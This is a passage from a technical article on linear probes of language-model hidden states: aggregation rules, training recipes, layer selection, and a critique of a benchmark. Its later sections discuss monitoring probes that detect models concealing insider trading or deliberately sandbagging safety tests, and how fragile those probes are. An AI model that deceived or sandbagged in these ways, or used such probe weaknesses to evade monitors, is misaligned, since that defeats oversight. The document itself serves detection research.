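McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their mean probe on Llama-3.3-70B takes 8,192 operations per token. Running a second copy of that model as a monitor would take about 140 billion, roughly 17 million times as many. The 8,192 figure matches the number of additions needed to add each hidden state to a running vector. Computing every token score takes a multiplication and an addition per entry, about twice as many operations, which is still negligible. These estimates assume that the monitored model is already running, so its hidden states require no extra computation. Checking old transcripts with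 a probe also requires running the model on them.

### Where the order of the steps matters

The equality holds only if every step between the hidden states and the score is linear. It fails if we apply the sigmoid to each token's score before averaging. For example, suppose text A has token scores of 9, −1 and −1, with b already added, and text B has 1, 1 and 1. If we average first, A scores 2.33 and B scores 1, which the sigmoid turns into 0.91 and 0.73. If we apply the sigmoid first, A averages 0.51 and B still averages 0.73, so the ranking reverses. The sigmoid limits each token's value to at most 1, so one extreme token can no longer dominate the average. McKenzie and colleagues average first and then apply the sigmoid once.

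The order of averaging also matters when a small neural network replaces the linear score, because such networks usually include a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a text has two tokens, and some quantity is 2 at one and −2 at the other. Averaging first gives 0, the same input the network would get if the quantity were 0 at both tokens. Applying the step to each token first gives 2 and 0, which average to 1. Kramár and colleagues describe one of their baselines in words as a network that takes a pooled or single-token vector, but their formula applies the network to every token and then averages the outputs. These descriptions would be equivalent for a linear probe, but they define different classifiers here, so anyone reproducing the result needs to know which is correct.

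Normalisation can break the equality too. Tyagi and Heimersheim also test a probe with no trained weights, which scores a text by

cos(z, c⁺) − cos(z, c⁻)

where c⁺ and c⁻ are the averages of the positive and negative training vectors. The cosine divides by the length of z. In the three-token example, dividing the average hidden state by its length and then taking the dot product with w gives 0.92. Dividing each hidden state by its own length and then averaging the dot products gives 0.57. One can still split the first number into token contributions afterwards, by dividing each token score by the length of z. But a monitor now has to keep a running vector rather than a running total, because the token scores alone do not determine that length.

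Standardisation is harmless by comparison. It subtracts a fixed number from each entry and divides by another, so that entries have mean zero and variance one on the training data. As long as we use the same numbers for tokens and averages, we can absorb them into w and b. It does matter whether we compute these numbers from tokens or from averages, because averages vary much less than single tokens.

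### Three recipes for a "mean probe"

The equality applies to a w that is already trained, and doesn't imply that every way of training w gives the same result. People use the name "mean probe" for at least three training recipes. In what follows, ℓ(y, s) is the logistic penalty on score s when the true label is y, z_i is the average hidden state of text i, and h_ij is the hidden state of its j-th token.

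| Recipe | What training minimises | Score of a new text |
|---|---|---|
| Train on averages | Σ_i ℓ(y_i, w·z_i + b) | Average of token scores, plus b |
| Train on tokens | Σ_i Σ_j ℓ(y_i, w·h_ij + b) | Average of token scores, plus b |
| Train on last tokens | Σ_i ℓ(y_i, w·h_i,last + b) | Average of token scores, plus b |

Training on averaged hidden states optimises the score that the probe will use. The scores of individual tokens do not matter, provided that their average is right. Kramár and colleagues and McKenzie and colleagues write their mean probes as averages of token scores, but they apply the penalty to the average. This is still training on averages, because the average of a linear probe's token scores equals its score on the averaged hidden state.

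Training on tokens gives every token the label of its text, so "the" in a hostile letter counts as a hostile token. Consider two positive texts, one with token scores of 1, 1 and 1 and the other with 4, 0 and −1. Both average 1, so training on averages gives each a penalty of 0.31. Training on tokens gives the first an average penalty of 0.31 per token and the second 0.67. More generally, the logistic penalty is convex (its graph curves upwards), which means that the penalty on an average is never larger than the average of the penalties:

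ℓ(y, (1/n) Σ_j s_j) ≤ (1/n) Σ_j ℓ(y, s_j)

Training on individual tokens therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss for the averaged hidden state, and favours directions along which all the tokens of a text agree. This probably makes the token-by-token display more meaningful. It also gives long texts more influence unless the loss is corrected for length, since a letter of 400 tokens contributes 80 times as many terms to the sum as a sentence of five. The number of training examples rises enormously, but tokens from the same text are so similar that the gain is much smaller than it looks.

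Training on last tokens optimises w to separate the classes at that one position. Averaging at test time also applies w to positions that training never covered, such as the early token "The" in "The refund is late.", where there is no reason to expect the same direction to work. The threshold also has to be chosen again, because averaged scores may be on a different scale from last-token scores.

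Some indirect evidence suggests that this transfer is poor. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) computed directions for truthfulness and sentiment from last tokens in three models. For both concepts and in every model, scoring only the last token separated the classes better than scoring every token and keeping the maximum. They did not compare the last token with the average, so the loss from averaging could be smaller.

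It's often hard to tell from a paper which recipe it used. Bajwa and Poesio define mean pooling as scoring every token and averaging the scores, a rule they take from the deception probes of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. That definition fits all three recipes, but elsewhere they mention fitting the directions on averaged hidden states, which suggests they trained on averages. Training and use may also differ on purpose. One baseline in Kramár and colleagues' study is trained on averages but at test time uses the maximum of a moving average of the token scores.

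### Finding the weights

Logistic regression is not the only way to find w. Marks and Tegmark's simpler method, which needs no optimiser, takes the difference between the class means:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the averages of the positive and negative training vectors. If all texts have the same length, training on averages and training on tokens give exactly the same w here, since an average of equal-sized averages is the average of everything. A natural choice for b puts the boundary halfway between the means, b = −w·(μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2.

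The weakness of this method is that it ignores how much the vectors vary within each class. Suppose the class means differ by (1, 1), but within each class the first entry has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. The second entry is a much better guide, yet the difference of means weights both equally. Fisher's linear discriminant corrects for this with the within-class covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each entry varies and how entries vary together:

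w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

In the example, this gives weights of 0.25 and 4. If both classes follow a normal distribution, the AUROC rises from about 0.75 to 0.93. Sadeghi and Becker note that when the classes are normal with a shared covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC, and that with unlimited data, logistic regression would find the same direction.

In practice the data are far from unlimited, and with fewer training examples than entries in a hidden state, the estimated Σ has no inverse. Adding a constant to its diagonal solves this:

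w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where I is the identity matrix. With a very large λ, the covariance hardly matters and w points along the difference of means. As λ shrinks, the correction gets stronger. If Σ has no inverse, however, shrinking λ towards zero does not lead to Fisher's discriminant. As Sadeghi and Becker show, it leads to the part of μ⁺ − μ⁻ that lies outside all the variation seen within the training classes. Along that direction every training example of a class has the same score, so the classes look perfectly separate, but this is an accident of having few examples and new texts will vary along it.

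Logistic regression has the same difficulty and a similar remedy. When a hyperplane separates the training examples perfectly, making the weights larger always lowers the penalty, so there is no best w. The usual fix, L2 regularisation, adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the total penalty. At the minimum,

λw = Σ_i (y_i − p_i) z_i

where p_i is the predicted probability for text i. If λ is very large, w is close to zero and every p_i is close to the share of positive examples. The right-hand side is then proportional to μ⁺ − μ⁻. So heavily regularised logistic regression is nearly the difference of means. At the other extreme, with λ close to zero and separable classes, Sadeghi and Becker point out that it tends towards the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes and depends only on the examples nearest the boundary.

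The right λ depends on the scale of the hidden states, which varies enormously between models. In Sadeghi and Becker's measurements, the average within-class variance per entry was about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. A value that regularises heavily in Llama may have no effect in Gemma. One can either standardise the inputs, as Bajwa and Poesio do before applying λ = 10, or express λ as a multiple of the average variance, as Sadeghi and Becker do.

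Bajwa and Poesio compared logistic regression with the difference of means on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the AUROC of their mean-aggregated probes on test sets that differ from the training data.

| Test set | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Deception: identical answers, different instructions | 0.992 | 0.974 |
| Deception: role-play with honest and dishonest answers | 0.654 | 0.706 |
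| High stakes: real conversations | 0.737 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy: replies to claims about arithmetic | 0.802 | 0.825 |

Logistic regression did better than the difference of means on three of the four tests, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped on all but the high-stakes test. The gap was clearer on high-stakes texts that resembled the training data. There, logistic regression raised AUROC only from 0.962 to 0.993, but it raised the detection rate at 1% false positives from 40% to 86%. That advantage nearly vanished on the real conversations, where the detection rates were 2% and 5%. Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer using the difference of means, which if anything favours that method.

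The difference of means is still useful. It takes almost no time to compute and has nothing to tune. It also works well when the examples come in pairs that differ only in the concept, because subtraction cancels whatever the two examples in a pair share.

### Choosing the layer

The standard way to choose the layer is cross-validation. Researchers divide the training texts into, say, five groups. For each layer, they train a probe on four groups and score it on the fifth, repeat this until each group has been held out once, and average the scores. They then pick the layer with the best average and train the final probe on all five groups.

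McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 this way for Llama-3.3-70B. Cross-validated accuracy rose up to about layer 30 and then fell slowly. Layer 30 did slightly better than layer 31 in a later run, but they kept their earlier choice. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer depends on the concept. In a 32-layer model, they chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes.

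The exact choice of layer often matters little. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio measured a cross-validated AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. Sadeghi and Becker fixed their layer in advance, at about 44% of each model's depth. When they later tried ten depths, the best one improved AUROC by at most 0.004, averaged over their three concepts.

Grouping matters when the texts resemble each other. If an honest and a deceptive version of the same conversation end up in different groups, the probe can recognise the conversation. Bajwa and Poesio keep such pairs together. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes for errors, goes further in one check by holding out whole base problems, so that no template or near-duplicate appears in both training and test data.

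Picking the best of many layers also inflates the winning score, because some of its lead is luck. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) computed difference-of-means probes from six datasets at all 80 layers, 480 probes in total. For each dataset, it kept the probe with the highest AUROC on one test set. The six selected probes then needed further tests to validate them.

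Comparing aggregation rules is harder because a layer that suits one rule may not suit another. Agarwal chose the layer using the simplest rule, the plain average, to avoid favoring whichever rule performed best. This seems sensible, but it may give the plain average a small advantage over rules that work best at other layers.

### When the optimiser passes for the aggregation rule

Papers that compare aggregation rules often train every probe with the same general-purpose optimiser, which can put the mean probe at a disadvantage.

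EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained mean probes with two optimisers, AdamW and LBFGS. AdamW, the usual choice for neural networks, takes many small steps based on the slope of the penalty. LBFGS also estimates how that slope changes, so it can take much better steps on a smooth problem like logistic regression. EleutherAI tried four strengths of weight decay, a form of regularisation, with five-fold cross-validation. The mean probes were generally more accurate with LBFGS. Attention probes with eight heads, meaning eight learned sets of token weights, always beat the mean probes trained with AdamW and usually beat those trained with LBFGS. Part of the apparent advantage of learned token weights therefore came from the optimiser.

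With a given L2 penalty, logistic regression has only one best solution, and any two optimisers that ran to the end would find it. If the results differ, at least one of them stopped early or the regularisation was not really the same. (Weight decay in AdamW does not act exactly like an L2 penalty.)

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report a much larger gap in an appendix. They trained a linear probe on public classification tasks using Gemma-2 9B and compared it with logistic regression results from earlier work on the same model. Their probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81, while the earlier logistic regression had 0.944 in the appendix's text and 0.951 in its table. The gap varied widely across tasks. The two methods did about equally well on news topics, but on a virtue ethics task the linear probe scored 0.67 and logistic regression 0.99.

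They attribute this to having tuned the learning rate and regularisation for attention-based probes, which have at least 10 to 100 times as many weights. This is plausible. They generally used 1,000 steps of AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001. AdamW typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, so each weight could move only about 0.1 from its starting point, which may not have been enough. Unlucky starting weights are probably not the cause, because the figures are medians over 100 random starts. However, the earlier results came from a different pipeline that may have differed in other ways, including which tokens it used, so the comparison is not clean.

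The mean probe in their main experiments, which did poorly, probably suffered from the same settings to some extent. Longer training can remove such differences. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) reports that probes trained on about 250,000 stories generally reached the same accuracy across setups, though some took longer. For smaller datasets, a quick check is to average the hidden states and fit an ordinary logistic regression with a standard solver. If this beats the original mean probe by a wide margin, the original was a poor test of averaging.

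## Choosing which tokens to average

Anyone who builds a mean-aggregated probe has to choose which tokens to average. Two probes with the same training texts, layer and solver can give different results if they average different tokens.

Suppose a system prompt tells an assistant never to admit that a refund is late, a customer asks about a refund, and the assistant replies that everything is on schedule. If we average every token of this exchange, the mean includes the instruction, so a probe for deception may learn to detect instructions to deceive, which is much easier. Averaging only the reply removes the instruction's tokens but not its influence, because attention carries information from the prompt into the reply's hidden states. We can also average only the last few tokens of the reply, or use the last token alone.

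Chat models also mark the beginning and end of each turn with special tokens. Four of these would make up almost half of the average for a five-token reply but about 1% for a 400-token reply, so leaving them out makes short and long replies more comparable. For a last-token probe, though, the token that closes the reply can be a good choice. It comes after the whole reply, and because it is the same token every time, its hidden state varies only with the context.

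### The first token

Many decoder-only models begin every text with a special token. Nothing comes before this token, so its hidden state is the same for every text, and a probe cannot use it to detect a concept.

Including the first token can distort an average because, in many models, a few entries of its hidden state are enormous, especially in the middle layers. The usual explanation is that an attention head's weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to put its weight somewhere. Models often learn to put it on the first token, and the extreme entries seem to be part of how they do so.

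Let c be the first token's constant hidden state. The average over n tokens is then

z = c/n + (1/n) Σ_{j≥2} h_j

If one token's hidden state c is 500 times as long as a typical hidden state, then in a text of 400 tokens its contribution to the average, c/n, is 1.25 times the typical length. If the other 399 tokens each have a hidden state of typical length, their combined contribution is shorter than that.

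The first token adds (w·c)/n to the probe's score. If all texts have the same length, this is a constant, and b absorbs it. Otherwise the score depends on length. With w·c = 60, for example, the first token adds 3 to the score of a 20-token text but only 0.15 to that of a 400-token text. If the positive training texts tend to be shorter than the negative ones, the probe can use length to separate them and appear to detect the concept. The simplest fix is to leave the first token out of the average.

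Another remedy is to divide each hidden state by its norm before averaging. Agarwal tested this and found almost no difference from the plain mean (an AUROC of 0.769 against 0.770). However, most of the passages had similar lengths, so the first token would have added nearly the same amount to each score even without this step. The result is therefore weak evidence about texts whose lengths vary widely.

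### Nineteen rules on the same passages

Agarwal's benchmark is the broadest comparison of these choices. It covers 17 concepts, including academic tone, hedging, toxicity and film-review sentiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The corpus has 37,693 passages from 20 public datasets. Most passages are 300 to 500 tokens long, but those for toxicity and deference can be much shorter. The main results are AUROCs averaged over all concepts and models, and the table includes 15 of the 19 rules.

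| Rule | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical: average four chunks, then average the results | 0.780 |
| Ten attention heads chosen by how well probes on them do | 0.773 |
| Mean weighted by the attention each token receives | 0.770 |
| Mean | 0.770 |
| Mean after scaling every hidden state to length 1 | 0.769 |
| Mean of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | 0.768 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.766 |
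| One random token | 0.765 |
| Last token | 0.764 |
| Mean of the last four tokens | 0.760 |
| Maximum of each entry | 0.748 |
| Mean of named entities | 0.738 |
| "CLS" | 0.663 |
| Mean weighted by word rarity | 0.606 |
| First token | 0.502 |

Agarwal reports that the rules differ significantly overall (p = 2 × 10⁻³⁶), with significant differences between 77 of the 171 pairs, many of which involve the weak rules at the bottom. Two rules had to differ by 8.1 in average rank to count as significantly different. The hierarchical rule had an average rank of 4.7, the mean 7.0 and the last token 13.1, so the hierarchical rule is significantly better than the last token, but the mean is not. The mean's lead of 0.006 in AUROC is also smaller than the paper's margin of error of about 0.01 for an average over 17 concepts.

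The paper is a preprint by a single author, and several of its results are odd enough to deserve a closer look.

**The hierarchical rule** is nearly the same as the plain mean, at least as the paper defines it. The rule splits a passage into four consecutive chunks of equal size, averages each chunk, and then averages the four results. If the number of tokens is divisible by four, this is exactly the plain mean. The rule splits a passage of 401 tokens into chunks of 101, 101, 101 and 98, so tokens in the last chunk get about 2% more weight than in a plain mean and the others get slightly less. In passages of 300 tokens or more, the extra weight never goes much above 3%.

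Such a small change seems unlikely to raise AUROC from 0.416 to 0.492 for conditionality ("if" and similar constructions) on Llama, or from 0.421 to 0.534 on Gemma. The two rules differ most on very short passages, yet their scores for toxicity and deference on Llama are within 0.005 of each other. The code may differ from the definition, for example by keeping the four averages separate. Until someone checks this, the hierarchical rule's first place is not a good reason to use it.

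**The random token** does surprisingly well. There is a respectable explanation for this. If h_k is the randomly chosen hidden state, then

w·h_k = w·z + (w·h_k − w·z)

The last part averages to zero over the tokens of a text, so it adds only noise. A random token therefore does nearly as well as the mean when token scores vary much less within texts than between them. This is plausible for a concept like academic tone, which affects almost every sentence and which attention can spread to every later token.

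But this does not fully explain why the scores match so closely. On film reviews with Llama, the mean scores 0.878 and the random token 0.877. If token scores are roughly normal, so close a match would require the standard deviation within a review to be less than a tenth of that between reviews. If token scores varied equally within and between reviews, the random token would score only about 0.80. The last token is also a single token, but its scores differ from those of the mean. It scores 0.934 on the film reviews, and 0.693 on conditionality, where the mean and the random token both score about 0.42. The mean and the random token may match because the code averages several random tokens instead of taking one. The 0.765 is therefore weak evidence that any single token is enough.

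**Weighting by rarity**, the method of Arora, Liang and Ma, reduces the weight of common words and then removes the direction that the averaged vectors share most strongly. The second step seems more likely than the first to be the main cause of the method's poor score. If half the passages are scientific abstracts and the other half Reddit posts, their strongest shared direction may well be the difference between the two, which the probe uses to tell them apart. Agarwal attributes the poor score to the first step, but averaging only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs also removes most common words and scores 0.768. On Llama, rarity weighting scores only 0.515 for academic tone but 0.904 for toxicity, where it does about as well as the mean.

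**The "CLS" rule**, named after BERT's special marker, is defined in the paper as taking the first hidden state, just like the first-token rule. Yet the CLS rule scores 0.663 and the first-token rule 0.502. A likely explanation is that the first-token rule uses the constant special token and the CLS rule uses the first real token after it. If so, that first real token alone identifies the "planning" passages perfectly on Llama (AUROC 1.000). Some positive examples of planning come from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides, so the probe may be detecting a standard opening rather than planning.

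### Scores below guessing

With averaged hidden states from Llama, six concepts in the benchmark have AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.43, well below the 0.5 of random guessing: causation, conditionality, contrast, hedging, legal formality and negation. Agarwal describes most of these scores as near chance and concludes that the hidden states do not represent the concepts well. However, with about 700 passages per class, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.015, so the scores are more than four standard errors below chance.

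For all six concepts, the passages come in matched pairs, where the negative passage is a copy of the positive one with the relevant words removed or replaced, for example by deleting "because". Agarwal scored the passages by five-fold cross-validation and does not mention keeping both passages of a pair in the same fold. If passages were assigned to folds at random, then for about four in five test passages, the other passage in the pair was in the training data with the opposite label.

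This can push scores below 0.5. Measure hidden states from their overall average, and suppose that both halves of a pair have nearly the same averaged vector u. A difference-of-means probe uses w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. If the positive passage is in the test group and its negative twin is among n negative training passages, the twin contributes −u/n to w. The test passage's score then includes

(−u/n)·u = −‖u‖²/n

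which is always negative. If the negative passage is the one in the test group, its positive twin adds +‖u‖²/n to its score. The probe therefore tends to rank positives below negatives unless the concept itself makes a large enough difference to outweigh this effect. Logistic regression has a similar problem, because a nearly identical training example carries the wrong label.

The CLS scores fit this explanation. Matched passages usually begin with the same word, so the opening token should not indicate whether "because" appears later. Yet CLS scores about 0.40 for causation, hedging, legal formality and negation on Llama, while the constant first token, which cannot be used to identify a passage's match, scores about 0.50. Of the seven concepts with matched pairs, only frustration scores well with the mean, at 0.874, perhaps because the rewriting changed those passages more.

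None of this proves that the pairs were split. One could find out by repeating the cross-validation on the published activations with each pair kept together. In the meantime it seems sensible to consider the other ten concepts separately. The per-concept scores for Llama give these averages:

| Concepts | Hierarchical | Mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.780 | 0.767 | 0.777 |
| Ten without matched pairs | 0.967 | 0.965 | 0.958 |
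| Seven with matched pairs | 0.514 | 0.485 | 0.518 |

The last token performs better than the mean across all 17 concepts, but worse on the ten without matched pairs. On those ten, the hierarchical rule's lead over the mean also shrinks, from 0.013 to 0.002. On Gemma, conditionality alone accounts for over three quarters of that lead.

Agarwal argues that averages over all concepts hide larger gaps, and that on six concepts of medium difficulty the hierarchical rule beats the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 in every model. But in the paper's detailed scores for Llama, only toxicity has a gap in that range, and the last token does better on conditionality and film-review sentiment.

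### Fitting and steering in the same benchmark

Agarwal also compared four ways of finding the concept direction. Averaged over all concepts and aggregation rules, the difference of means scored 0.737, logistic regression 0.731, the main direction of variation in the differences between positive and negative passages 0.706, and a variant of Zou and colleagues' method 0.591. Agarwal concludes that the choice of fitting method matters about nine times as much as the choice of tokens. But this compares the 0.146 gap between the best and worst fitting methods with the 0.016 gap between the hierarchical and last-token rules. The best and worst aggregation rules are 0.278 apart, and the difference of means and logistic regression differ by only 0.006.

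It is unclear which method produced the main results. The paper describes them as the scores of logistic probes, but their average over the 19 rules is 0.737, exactly the figure for the difference of means, and the two also match for Llama alone. The comparison between the methods may also be unfair to logistic regression, which the paper reports does as well or better on easy concepts and worse on hard ones, most of which use matched pairs. Roughly this pattern would appear if the pairs were split between training and test data and logistic regression fitted the misleading twins more closely.

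The benchmark also tested steering, which means adding the concept direction to the hidden states while the model writes. A separate classifier measured the change in the share of tokens expressing the concept. Most changes were within 0.05 of zero, and the differences between aggregation rules were barely distinguishable from random variation in the generated text. For bureaucratic style on Llama, the averaged hidden states gave an AUROC of 1.000, but steering with the resulting direction lowered the share by 0.095. For numerical precision, detection was slightly worse (0.977), but steering raised the share by 0.101. The rule that selects attention heads came second in detection, but its steering effect on Llama and Gemma was almost zero or slightly negative. The plain mean was among the more consistent rules for steering. Sadeghi and Becker likewise found that the best direction for probing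 is usually not the best one for steering.

### Averaging a response to detect deception

Apollo Research's deception probes show how useful averaging can be. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One of their training sets contains pairs in which the model makes the same factual statement, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to be deceptive. Another contains honest and deceptive responses in simple role-playing scenarios.

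The choice of tokens matters in the first training set because, if the average included the instructions, the probe could separate the pairs by the words "honest" and "deceptive". The statements have the same words in both versions, so a probe trained only on their tokens has to rely on how the instructions change the hidden states. That change can appear at every token of the statement, which is a good reason to average over all of them.

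Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a new response by averaging its token scores. They tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on safety tests. The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of chat responses unrelated to deception, the probe detected 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

These are strong results for such a simple probe, but the 1% false-alarm rate applies to ordinary chat. False alarms could be more common for honest responses in situations that invite deception, such as a truthful answer about a suspicious trade. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

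### When the choice of tokens reverses a result

A small experiment from September 2026 shows how fragile a deception probe's results can be. In an earlier test, the experimenter trained probes on Apollo's role-playing data and applied them to its sandbagging data, in which a model deliberately answers some multiple-choice questions wrong. On five models smaller than Apollo's, the AUROCs were between 0.157 and 0.273, so the probes usually ranked honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

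The experimenter suspected that the response format was responsible. The role-playing responses are free dialogue, whereas the sandbagging responses follow a fixed structure with tags and reasoning. To test this, the experimenter replaced each sandbagging response with one standard sentence giving the same answer, and compared two probes. One used the average over the whole response in both training and testing, and the other used the average over the last four tokens.

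The experimenter chose the four-token window from exploratory results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then fixed the procedure and main measure before running the confirmation test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. That test used 287 training examples and 912 sandbagging responses.

| Tokens averaged | Original responses | Standard sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
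| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same replacement raised one AUROC and lowered the other. The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The experimenter later found that, in some training examples, the code had mistakenly started a new assistant message instead of continuing the existing one. Correcting this only reduced the difference to 0.395.

This is good evidence that the choice of tokens can determine the direction of an effect, but much weaker evidence about why. The standard sentence removed the reasoning as well as the format, including the reasoning for which a response had been labeled deceptive. A sentence such as "my answer is B" may not express deception at all. Removing only the tags had not helped in the exploratory tests, which counts against the simplest version of the formatting explanation.

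Another problem is that the sandbagging questions come from different datasets, and the dataset alone predicted a question's label with an AUROC of 0.946. Nobody knows whether the probes relied on this correlation. The pattern also appeared within each dataset, but one had only 21 deceptive responses and another only 29 honest ones.

The confirmation test covered only one standard sentence and one model, which had already appeared in the earlier study. On Gemma-2-9B-it, the exploratory tests showed almost no effect with whole-response averaging. The test also doesn't replicate Apollo's detector, whose released settings leave out the earlier reasoning that the whole-response average included here. The large difference between the two averages doesn't show that either probe works, since both scored below 0.5 on the standard sentence and the best result in the table was only 0.577.

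### Choosing between the mean and the last token

Training a language model shapes each hidden state to help predict the next token, at its own position or at later ones. It does not specifically train the last token's hidden state to summarise the text. Whether the last token is a good place to probe therefore depends on whether predicting the text after it requires the concept at that position.

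The hidden state at the last token often contains information about the concept. If a prompt ends by asking whether the preceding letter is hostile, the model has to compute an answer at the end of the question, which is why Zou and colleagues could use the last token of a prompt that asked about the concept. Marks and Tegmark used the final full stop of a short factual statement, which is also a good choice because whether the statement is true may affect what follows. The last token is also the natural choice for predicting what a model is about to do. In one experiment, Sadeghi and Becker used the last token of a question, before the model had produced any answer, to predict whether it could answer correctly.

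Agarwal's passages were a harder test of the last token. They were cut to 300–500 tokens, so they can end mid-sentence, where predicting the next word may depend more on grammar and the current topic than on an overall judgement. Even so, the last token came close to the mean on most concepts, which suggests that tone and subject help predict almost any next word. Its average AUROC varied more between models (0.751 to 0.777) than the mean's did (0.767 to 0.775). For film-review sentiment, the last token did better than the mean on Llama (0.934 against 0.878) but worse on Gemma (0.905 against 0.922).

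When a concept runs through a long text and no question follows it, the mean over the text's tokens is the safer default. The last token is worth trying when the text ends in a verdict or the model is about to give one. Appending a question can prompt the model for a verdict, but it adds tokens to process, and the probe may partly measure how the model would answer that question.

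## Why averaging dilutes local signals, and what taking the maximum does instead

A customer's letter might contain one threatening token among 399 tokens of polite complaint. A mean-aggregated probe gives that token only 1/400 of the total weight. The probe may still detect the threat, depending on how high the token scores, how much the other scores vary and how long the letter is.

### How a local signal shrinks

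Suppose every token score in a negative text is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In a positive text, k of the n tokens have an extra δ on top of this noise. The average score of a positive text is then higher by kδ/n. Averaging also shrinks the noise, because independent errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average is σ/√n. Measured in standard deviations, the gap between the classes is

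(kδ/n) / (σ/√n) = kδ/(σ√n)

If we call this ratio d, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x. The √2 is there because AUROC compares two texts, each with its own noise.

When every token carries the signal, k equals n and the ratio is √n·δ/σ, so longer texts are easier to classify. When k stays fixed, averaging dilutes the signal and the ratio falls as the text grows. Making the letter four times as long halves the ratio. To keep the ratio constant, k has to grow in proportion to √n.

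Taking the highest token score avoids this division by n, but the highest score in a text without the concept rises with length. For large n it grows roughly as σ√(2 ln n). This formula gives 3.5σ for 400 tokens, a little above the true average of about 3.0σ. The growth is very slow, and the average reaches only about 4.2σ for 40,000 tokens. A single token with an extra 6σ will usually stand out at either length.

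The table compares the two rules on texts of 400 tokens.

| Extra score in positive texts | kδ/(σ√n) | AUROC of the mean | AUROC of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2σ on all 400 tokens | 4 | 0.998 | 0.65 |
| 1.5σ on 20 neighbouring tokens | 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.8 |
| 6σ on one token | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.998 |

For a given text length, the shift in the mean depends only on the total extra score, which is 80σ, 30σ and 6σ in the three rows. The single strong token raises the mean by 0.015σ, while noise shifts it by about 0.05σ between texts. The maximum detects the faint signal poorly because that signal raises it by only 0.2σ, while the highest noise score varies by nearly 0.4σ between texts.

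Averaging can still detect a concept that appears in only part of the text. With seven tokens at 6σ instead of one, the mean's AUROC would be about 0.93.

### Correlated noise and attention

These figures assume that the errors of different tokens are independent, which is too generous to the mean. A letter about a hospital might score slightly high for hostility at almost every token because of its subject. If any two token scores in the same text have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

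σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

which approaches ρσ² as n grows. Beyond some length, then, more tokens stop helping. With ρ = 0.1, averaging 400 tokens reduces the noise only as much as averaging about ten independent ones would. The mean's AUROC for the faint signal on every token drops from 0.998 to 0.67. The maximum's figures hardly change. It still scores about 0.998 for the single strong token, and its AUROC for the faint signal falls from 0.65 to about 0.62.

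Attention can counteract this dilution by spreading a local signal across many tokens. In a decoder-only model, every token after the threat can attend to it. Suppose the threat is at position 100 and raises the score of each of the 300 tokens after it by 0.2σ. The total extra score rises from 6σ to 66σ, and with independent noise the mean's AUROC rises from 0.58 to 0.99. If the threat is the last word of the letter, there are no later tokens to raise the total, and the AUROC stays at 0.58. A mean-aggregated probe may therefore detect a threat near the beginning of a letter but miss the same threat at the end.

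The amount of this spreading depends on the model and the concept. A model is more likely to carry information forward if it helps predict later tokens. A threat may well change the rest of the letter, so it is more likely to be carried forward than a misspelled street name, which probably won't affect what follows.

### Two properties in one token

Even without noise, averaging can lose information about which features occur in the same token. Suppose hidden states have two entries, one for whether the token concerns the refund and one for whether it expresses annoyance. In letter A, one token has (1, 1) and another has (0, 0), so the customer is annoyed about the refund. In letter B, the two tokens have (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the annoyance is about something else. Both letters average to (0.5, 0.5), so a probe on the average can't tell them apart.

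Both letters average to (0.5, 0.5), so no classifier, linear or not, can separate them from the average alone. With w = (1, 1), however, the token scores are 2 and 0 in letter A and 1 and 1 in letter B, so the maximum is 2 for A and 1 for B.

Averaging loses less information if the model has already combined the two properties. An earlier layer might have added a separate component to the hidden state for "annoyed about the refund", which would remain in the average like any other component. Averaging removes only the combinations that the model has not yet computed by the layer being probed.

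### The maximum and the rules between it and the mean

Max aggregation computes

s_max = max_j (w·h_j) + b

A monitor can compute the maximum by storing only the highest token score so far. The maximum never falls as a text continues, so a long apology after a threat doesn't lower the score the threat produced. For the same reason, a single anomalous high score is permanent, and a threshold chosen on short texts will cause more false alarms on very long ones.

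Two other rules fall between the maximum and the mean. The maximum of rolling means averages the scores in every window of m consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

s_roll = max_i (1/m) Σ_{j=i}^{i+m−1} w·h_j + b

A top-k average instead takes the k highest scores, wherever they occur, and averages them. Here k is the number of scores kept, not the number of tokens with the signal. Both rules reduce to the maximum when the window is one token long or only one score is kept, and to the mean when the window is as long as the text or every score is kept. The next table shows the results of all four rules on two short texts, leaving out b.

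| Token scores | Mean | Maximum | Best window of two | Average of top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
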